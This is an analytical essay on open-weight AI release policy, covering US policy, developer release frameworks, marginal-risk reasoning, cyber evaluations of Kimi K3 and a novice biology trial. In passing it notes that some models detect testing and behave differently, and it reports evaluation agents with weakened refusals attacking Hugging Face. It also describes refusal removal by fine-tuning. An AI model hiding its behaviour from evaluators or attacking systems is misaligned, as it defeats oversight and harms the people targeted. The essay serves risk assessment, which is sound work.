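Even careful download counts are a poor measure of how many users a model has. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's deduplicated internal records because the public numbers are less precise. Download totals also favour older models. No model released in 2026 had reached Hugging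 Face's top 25 by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so these totals are a poor measure of demand for K3.

OpenRouter's data are a closer measure of actual use because they track how much text the models process. But they cover only one service, and the 72.7 percent figure covers only leading open models. Lambert and Brand found the same trend in downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter traffic, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025. The trend is well established, though the size of the lead remains uncertain.

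### What American developers would have to release

A Chinese lead doesn't justify every American release. If a Chinese model is already public, releasing an equally capable American model probably adds little danger. But a more capable American model could give people abilities that no model they can already download provides, and competition with China would not make those abilities safer.

Supporters of wider release can answer that matching Chinese models isn't enough to win users. Lambert and Brand argue that people who want an open model usually pick the best one, so a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption. The Manhattan Institute accepts that this leaves developers a narrow target, since their open models must beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and not give away the company's valuable methods. It proposes giving AI companies antitrust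 protection so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The popularity of OpenAI's gpt-oss models suggests that an American company can attract users to its open models without releasing its best ones. By May 2026, people had downloaded the larger gpt-oss model 37.8 million times, about six times as often as the next most popular model in its size class, according to Lambert and Brand. The smaller one also led its class, with 68.3 million downloads. OpenAI had stronger closed models throughout that period. Even if the criteria in its Microsoft contract set a commercial ceiling, OpenAI could still release open models that many people use.

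More permissive licences might also help. In late 2025 The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, counted about 20 American labs and about 20 Chinese labs releasing good open models, but many of the American labs published smaller models under stricter terms. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Loosening the licence on a model that is already public reduces the developer's commercial control but adds little danger.

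Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China suggests that Beijing may now need to set limits. K3 also costs more than three times as much per token as its predecessor and has a stricter licence. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their strongest models, American companies would have less reason to publish theirs, although any they did publish would face weaker competition.

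### US policy from 2024 to 2026

The federal government has moved from leaving open weights alone to promoting them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study their risks and benefits. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave weights unrestricted for now, keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. It judged the danger by marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology.

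President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in July the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan treated open models as a strategic asset that could become a global standard in business and research. It proposed making it easier for startups and academics to get computing power, and left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly.

The 2026 letter largely asked the government to keep to this plan while some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The NTIA had made its support conditional on the evidence about risk. The Action Plan put more weight on competition with other countries, which is a reason to promote American models but not necessarily to leave Chinese ones unrestricted.

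The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects to restrictions more broadly. It considers government limits more dangerous than open models, because officials would favour one kind of product over another and American developers would lose ground abroad. It also worries that central control could let a government interfere with access to information. Cato cites the Hugging Face attack as a case where an open model's flexibility helped, though it wrongly names Anthropic's Claude as the attacker.

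Cato argues that concerns about cyberattacks apply to AI generally and don't justify special rules for open models. Cato does not address the fact that nobody can recall an open model if a danger emerges later. The letter's signers acknowledge this but still oppose a ban because they think defenders need capable models and closed models carry their own risks.

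## The case for releasing weights only after capability tests

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. On 27 July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on open weights, partly to answer accusations that the company wanted a ban.

### Anthropic's position

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

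His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trained in secret for the Chinese army.

He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may well be riskier here, because developers lose control of them. But he points out that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

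Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests. Only the tests would directly affect whether a developer may publish weights. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of them because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

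He agrees with the letter's signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face attack, in which an open model helped the defenders, is evidence about cybersecurity, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Both sides could be right about their own example, which is a reason to test for each kind of danger separately.

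### Whether testing serves Anthropic's business

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes a broader version of the charge, that Anthropic is using China and safety to justify rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow, and that open development will quietly end.

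Amodei agrees that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have removed Kimi K3 from the American market, where it is cheaper than Anthropic's Fable 5.

The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Action against distillation would make its models harder to copy. Testing costs money, and a company that gives its model away has less revenue to pay for it. A closed developer whose model fails a test can add filters and try again, but an open developer has to change the model itself, so the same test would stop more open models than closed ones. That is the right result if open weights really are more dangerous, but Anthropic would benefit commercially even if its motives were entirely about safety.

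The exemption for less capable models is the main protection for small developers. Mishcon de Reya considers it the right structure but doubts that AI laboratories should set the threshold alone. A threshold near the current frontier would affect a handful of well-funded companies, while a much lower one would also cover university groups, which can't employ biologists and hackers to test a model. Large developers mostly set their own thresholds for now, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight AI, assigns that job to government AI safety institutes, outside experts and international oversight bodies.

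### Three sets of release criteria

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the Microsoft contract and its undefined "capability criteria". The April 2025 version applied when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Meta's rules are in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for any developer of advanced open models. Researchers at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote it.

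| | OpenAI | Meta | Tse and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What testers measure | Ability to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to speed up AI research; for gpt-oss, also the abilities of versions fine-tuned to do harm | Ability to contribute to specific biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control scenarios, with extra fine-tuning tests for open weights | Worst-case abilities after tampering, the risk added to existing tools and models, and society's ability to cope |
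| What blocks an open release | A "High" rating, unless safeguards are sufficient | A "high" or "critical" rating, unless safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Crossing a red line; lesser risks can lead to a restricted or staged release |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The developer, with an outside audit for the most capable models |

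OpenAI rates a model High if it could widen existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI can still sell access to a closed model with this rating if it uses filters and monitoring. An open model is released with only its trained refusals as a safeguard, so a High rating probably rules out publishing the weights in practice. This is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before deciding whether to release it.

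Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that OpenAI found gpt-oss not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models. They concede that this comparison may seem sensible, but object that the standard keeps shifting and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Other developers keep releasing stronger models, and OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has some power over releases, but it is not an outside body.

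Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without publishing comparable tests. A strict developer can therefore do little to limit what the public can download if its competitors are less careful. This is the best argument for Amodei's wish to make testing mandatory and global, but it is also why that would be so hard to achieve.

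### How Meta tests a model

Meta publishes some of its pass marks. For hacking, testers start with simple puzzles, each typically involving one weakly defended machine, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and need not test further. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and runs harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, or writes working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

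If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it also fine-tunes the model on relevant tasks to estimate the most a hostile user could get out of it. It then has to judge whether the safeguards would hold against people who can retrain the model as well as people who can only prompt it.

A puzzle score is only a rough guide to danger. Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established methods like this one. A model that scores 74 percent is about as dangerous as one that scores 76, but only the second has to take the harder tests. Meta's reasonable defence is that it uses the easy tests to decide where to look more closely and bases the final rating on realistic attacks. That works as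 long as no dangerous model does badly on the puzzles.

The standards for refusals are easier to criticise. Meta gives the example of a biology test that models above the "moderate" level would have to pass. To pass, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass even if up to 60 percent of its answers to these jailbreaks were unsafe. Meta may demand more in riskier cases, and it would need to for an open model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove trained refusals, so a refusal score alone is weak evidence of how a model will behave a month after release.

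Meta's Chief AI Officer supervises both the testing and the release decision. The board and an internal compliance group oversee the process, but no outsider can block a release. Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier release, including its test results, its reasons for the release and any known problems with the tests. Outsiders can then criticise the decision, but for an open model their criticism may come too late to change it.

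### Muse Glimmer and its larger successor

In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from the much larger Muse Spark. With about 30 billion weights, Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a good home computer. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, published a copy of Meta's documentation as *Muse Glimmer 30B*. According to that documentation, Meta did not count the model as "Frontier AI" because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, so Meta's framework did not apply. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

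Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the other two from the ratings of an earlier version of Muse Spark, reasoning that the smaller model was weaker. This is sensible for raw ability. But Meta's rules call for extra fine-tuning tests when it publishes weights, and it first offered Muse Spark as a closed model. If Meta tested Muse Spark only for closed use, a Muse Glimmer fine-tuned for hacking might be better at it than the version of Muse Spark that Meta rated.

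Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, which people could already download, on all six chemistry and biology tests that Meta reported. Meta took this as a sign that releasing Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. On a virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37 percent, well below K3's 48 percent. On a test about laboratory procedures, it scored 80.2 percent to K3's 81.9 percent, although K3 has roughly 90 times as many weights. The scores support Meta's conclusion, but they also show that some benchmarks barely distinguish a small model from a very large one.

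In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight version of Muse Spark itself. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training, because people can modify open models, and that the model met criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new name suggests that Meta has renamed or replaced the rules described above. This decision was much harder than the one on Muse Glimmer, because Meta could no longer argue that the model was weaker than Muse Spark.

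### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues would test open models more strictly the more capable they are relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model at the same level would go through standard tests. One well below that level would need only a simplified evaluation, and the developer community would largely govern itself. This partly answers the objection about cost, because most open models are in this last group and their developers would have little to do.

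Reviewers then place each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts or delays the release, for example by giving access only to approved researchers or by offering the model through an API while testing continues. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Z.AI followed a yellow-zone path with GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely, and published it in full after finishing its safety tests.

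Reviewers choose a zone by considering where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework has no formula for combining these judgments. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it or how. Whether a model is acceptable could also change over time, depending on how well hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers have prepared.

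However, a model's distance behind the closed frontier is an imperfect measure of its danger. A criminal may have no access to the best closed model, or only to a version that refuses to help him, so an open model he can download may help him do more harm even if it is less capable. The distance also grows whenever closed developers improve their best models, without making the open model any safer. Finally, a developer has to test a model's dangerous abilities to learn how far behind the frontier they are, which limits how much the simplified evaluation can leave out.

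The boundaries are also vague. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten in 2025. Reviewers could disagree about whether that gap counts as parity, and their decision would affect Z.AI's models. Z.AI therefore helped write rules that could determine how closely anyone examines its own products. That is no worse than OpenAI or Meta writing their own rules, but it is a reason to have someone else set the boundaries.

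### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a new model. After fine-tuning, the model solves 80 percent of one category of Meta's simple hacking puzzles, and in one of ten attempts it breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. Two models that anyone can download already do equally well, and the best closed models do far better. The company's testers trained away the model's refusals in one afternoon.

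Under Meta's rules, the puzzle score leads to a provisional "high" rating, and the successful attack makes that rating final. Meta may publish the weights only if its safeguards reduce the risk even from users who can retrain the model. They don't, so Meta has to keep the weights private. It could still sell access to the model behind filters, or offer it to software companies that want to find flaws in their own products.

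Reviewers using Tse and colleagues' framework would first consider that the model is well below the best closed models and that two equivalent models are already in circulation. Since releasing it would add little to what attackers can do, they would probably put it in the green zone, and the company could publish it. They might choose yellow if they thought the earlier releases were a mistake. If the network attack crossed one of the framework's red lines for cyber offence, they would have to suspend the release, whatever competitors had done.

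The verdicts differ because under Meta's scenarios, the baseline is what attackers could do without frontier AI, while Tse and colleagues ask what the model adds to the models attackers already have. Meta might be more lenient in practice than its scenarios suggest, because it cited the abilities of larger open models when it released Muse Glimmer.

Meta's scheme could be the more permissive one if the company had a different model, one that was poor at hacking but better than any closed model at changing people's political opinions. Meta's framework covers large-scale scams as a cyber risk, but its three areas don't include political persuasion, so only the company's other review processes could stop the release. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and they would give a model that exceeded the frontier their most intensive review.

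### Deciding who the attacker is before testing

All these schemes depend on tests that can miss dangers. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have used the wrong prompts or too little fine-tuning. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Meta tries to account for this when it interprets results, but a developer can't be sure it has caught every case.

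In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a company with Anthropic's resources can't reach a clear answer about its own model, mandatory tests will often be inconclusive too. Regulators would have to decide whether an inconclusive result blocks release. The developer of a closed model can release it and monitor its use, as Anthropic could with Opus 4.6, but that isn't possible with open weights.

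Zhang proposes that developers specify the imagined attacker before testing begins. Developers often test whether a model could help "a novice" or "a skilled actor" without defining either. Zhang would have them rate the attacker on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to medical researchers publishing their analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust the question to suit the result.

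For example, one profile might describe a biology graduate working alone for six months with $5,000 and no laboratory. Another might describe a criminal group with ten programmers, rented servers and two years to work. A test that gives ordinary volunteers a chatbot for an afternoon would reveal little about what either could do with the model. For the first profile, testers could recruit biology graduates, give them realistic time and money, and measure whether the model helps them. For the second, testers would also need to fine-tune the model, since the group has the skills and equipment to do so.

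Profiles like these make it easier to compare results from different companies. Developers using them also have to state which attackers they have left out. But for open models, a profile can't treat each attacker separately. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the modified version for ordinary users to download. The profile therefore has to assume that the biology graduate has access to the criminal group's version. Profiles also don't solve the problem of models that behave differently in tests, and Zhang doesn't address how much risk is acceptable.

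Testing can also cause harm before a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately weakened their refusals. Mishcon de Reya uses the case to argue that closed weights do not guarantee safety. A rule about releases would not have stopped the attack. Any rule that requires more testing of dangerous abilities should also require testers to isolate the models properly.

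### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The rules so far can stop a developer from publishing a model but never require publication. The Manhattan Institute wants a law that would make testing a route to more open releases. Its proposal starts from the antitrust safe harbor that the leading American laboratories are asking Congress for. Competitors that share information and coordinate their responses to customers can break competition law, so the laboratories want legal protection when they work together against theft and distillation.

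The Manhattan Institute would grant this protection only to laboratories that publish capable, independently tested open models on a schedule. The schedule matters because American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so a startup choosing a model to build on doesn't know whether it will have a successor. Laboratories withhold even their older models partly because they fear competitors will distil them, and the legal protection is meant to reduce that fear.

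An independent evaluator would be better than companies judging their own models, and a laboratory that disliked the terms could decline the safe harbor. Large companies would bear most of the cost of testing, since a university or small startup has little use for the safe harbor. But the arrangement could hurt some startups that make their money from open models, because they would have to compete with regular free releases from the country's richest laboratories.

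The harder problem is what to do when a model fails. If the laboratory loses its protection, it has a strong reason to push the evaluator for a pass. If it keeps the protection without publishing anything, a laboratory that never wanted to release its weights has a reason to submit models that will fail. Congress could require any laboratory whose model fails to submit an older or smaller one within a few months. Congress would also need to define "capable", or laboratories could meet the schedule with models that nobody wants.

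Anthropic would have some trouble objecting to such a law on principle, because it wants action against distillation, calls safe open models a public good and thinks tests should decide which ones are safe. But it has commercial reasons to oppose the law, since a good free model would compete with the ones it sells.

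## How much danger an open release adds

Developers can use test results to settle whether to publish a model only if testers can tell how much danger the release would add. OpenAI's researchers tried to measure this in detail before the gpt-oss release in August 2025. Their study is the obvious precedent for other developers, though open models have improved a good deal since.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

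OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful tasks to find out the most an attacker could do with it. Developers usually published refusal scores, which could not show this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers got the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then made one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They left out the third danger OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold for it.

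They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
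| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The retrained model scored higher than human experts on the written answers but lower on debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so the extra training seems to have added fairly little new knowledge.

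The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. The model managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and stopped too early, and more hacking practice did not fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching for flaws in software on his own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably expose him.

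OpenAI researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not significantly advance what was already possible. The company's leaders considered this finding when they decided to release the model.

The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated the lead of gpt-oss. Correcting for this would strengthen the study's conclusion. But they had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The study also compares gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in biology. By then, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The study therefore places gpt-oss slightly below a model that OpenAI considered safe enough, but doesn't show that it is far below the strongest model on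 sale.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus a baseline, and people who agree about the model's abilities can still disagree about the baseline. Suppose testers give 100 hacking problems to people with some technical training, and those using a new open model solve 50. The testers have already run the same test with other kinds of help. All the scores here are invented.

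| Help available without the new model | Problems solved | Difference with the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The internet alone | 20 | +30 |
| The best open model already released | 45 | +5 |
| The best closed model, safeguards off | 70 | −20 |

A critic of the release can correctly calculate that it adds 30 points, while the developer can correctly calculate that it adds 5, or even that it is 20 points weaker than what exists.

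The comparison with the internet measures how much AI helps in total. This is useful for deciding whether society should worry about such models at all, but it overstates the effect of this release, because people can already download the model that scores 45. The comparison with the best closed model understates the effect, because the version sold to the public has its safeguards on. If a criminal can solve only 25 problems with that version, it is less useful to him than the open model he already has.

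The sensible baseline for a single release is the best help a given attacker could get without it. For this criminal, that is the older open model, so the release adds 5 points. For a spy agency that has obtained the unrestricted closed model, it adds nothing. The added danger can't be negative, because an attacker can ignore a weaker tool. Since it varies with the attacker, a single number for everybody would hide these differences.

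OpenAI's comparison with o3 without refusals corresponds to the last row of the table. It fairly tests whether gpt-oss was stronger than anything an attacker could conceivably use. But if o3's safeguards worked well in practice, many attackers had worse alternatives than the study assumed, and gpt-oss increased their capabilities by more than this comparison suggests. The comparison with open models avoids this problem, and Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

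Testers also have to treat both models equally, so if they retrain the new one for hacking, they should do the same to the old one. In the example, retraining might lift the older model from 45 to 49 and cut the difference to one point. OpenAI's researchers said they couldn't afford to do this for every rival. Models with equal scores can also differ in cost and reliability. If the new model runs on a laptop and the old one needs a server full of chips, many more people can use the new one.

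According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so two companies can report very different amounts of added risk for similar models. The baseline also shifts, as Özcan and colleagues objected. If a rival publishes a model that scores 52 the week before the release, the 5-point difference disappears.

### When small additions accumulate

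Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model. The first release raises the best open score from 45 to 50. The next four score 55, 60, 65 and 70, and each passes because its developer compares it only with the release before. After five releases, anyone can download a tool as good as the unrestricted closed model in the table, and no developer has had to decide whether that is acceptable.

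The harm can grow faster than the scores. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack in about 11 percent of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). At 85 percent per step it completes 20 percent of attempts, at 90 percent 35 percent, and at 95 percent 60 percent. After three releases, each 5 points better than the last, the attack is more than five times as likely to succeed. Real steps are not independent, but unreliable models do tend to fail at long tasks in this way.

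The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable on its own. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In the example, developers could agree on a ceiling of 60, whatever other models are available. The model that scores 65 would then stay private even though it adds only 5 points.

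A ceiling that only careful developers follow protects hardly anyone once a competitor publishes a model that scores 65. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that can't control its competitors. A government that can set rules for all developers should consider total risk instead, as should companies willing to act together. Much of the argument about open weights comes from people confusing the two. As a partial remedy, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the accumulated progress should change the threshold for release.

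### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open and closed models shows how much better the closed baseline is, and it gives defenders some warning. A company with access to the best closed model can look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can download an equally good one.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

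The method favors open models, since it counts one as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the closed model. If Epoch instead requires the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

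The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and for longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

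| What the testers measured | Period | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking (AISI) | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

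Open models thus fell slightly further behind in general ability but caught up somewhat in hacking. The two organisations used different tests and periods, so this is only weak evidence that hacking is a special case. The lag also varies across other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled furniture. These measurements include no comparable series for biology, and AISI says that its hacking results can't support conclusions about other abilities.

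A lag measured in months also describes only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps on the same schedule. A defender who treated the four-month lag as a forecast could be badly wrong, most likely by expecting the danger too early, which is less harmful than expecting it too late.

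### What newer open models have changed

The gpt-oss study was reassuring partly because o3 was stronger than gpt-oss and because every model failed in the simulated networks. Both reasons are now out of date. On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for K2.6 and o3 overlap, but the closed model that OpenAI used as a high benchmark in August 2025 now looks no stronger than an open one.

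The change is easier to see in hacking. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

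The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in and told it to attack. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path through it, so a well-run company would be much harder to attack. K3 succeeded in one of ten trials, but an attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

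K3 did less well at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The testers used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

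These results again show that the danger K3 adds depends on which models it is compared with. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by six steps and eight percentage points, a difference that is hard to dismiss, but it was far behind the best American models. However, the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, while K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. For an attacker without special access, K3 was therefore less far behind the American models than it was in these tests.

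Price also affects the danger. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these on the network attack, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Tests that give each model the same number of attempts don't measure this advantage.

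A developer who repeated OpenAI's study today would compare their model with much stronger open ones. That model could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still add almost no danger beyond what K3 poses. OpenAI's researchers had already written that, if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and that releasing models safely would then probably require new methods.

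### A laboratory trial with novices

So far the biology evidence has come from written tests. A model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be little help to a novice doing that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help such novices, using 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In a properly equipped laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

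All the participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI chatbots, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

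| Result | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is the main result, which the researchers had specified in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. The second difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third met that standard but deserves less weight, because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions and was one of several comparisons.

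Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter as many successes with AI as without it to 2.6 times as many. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

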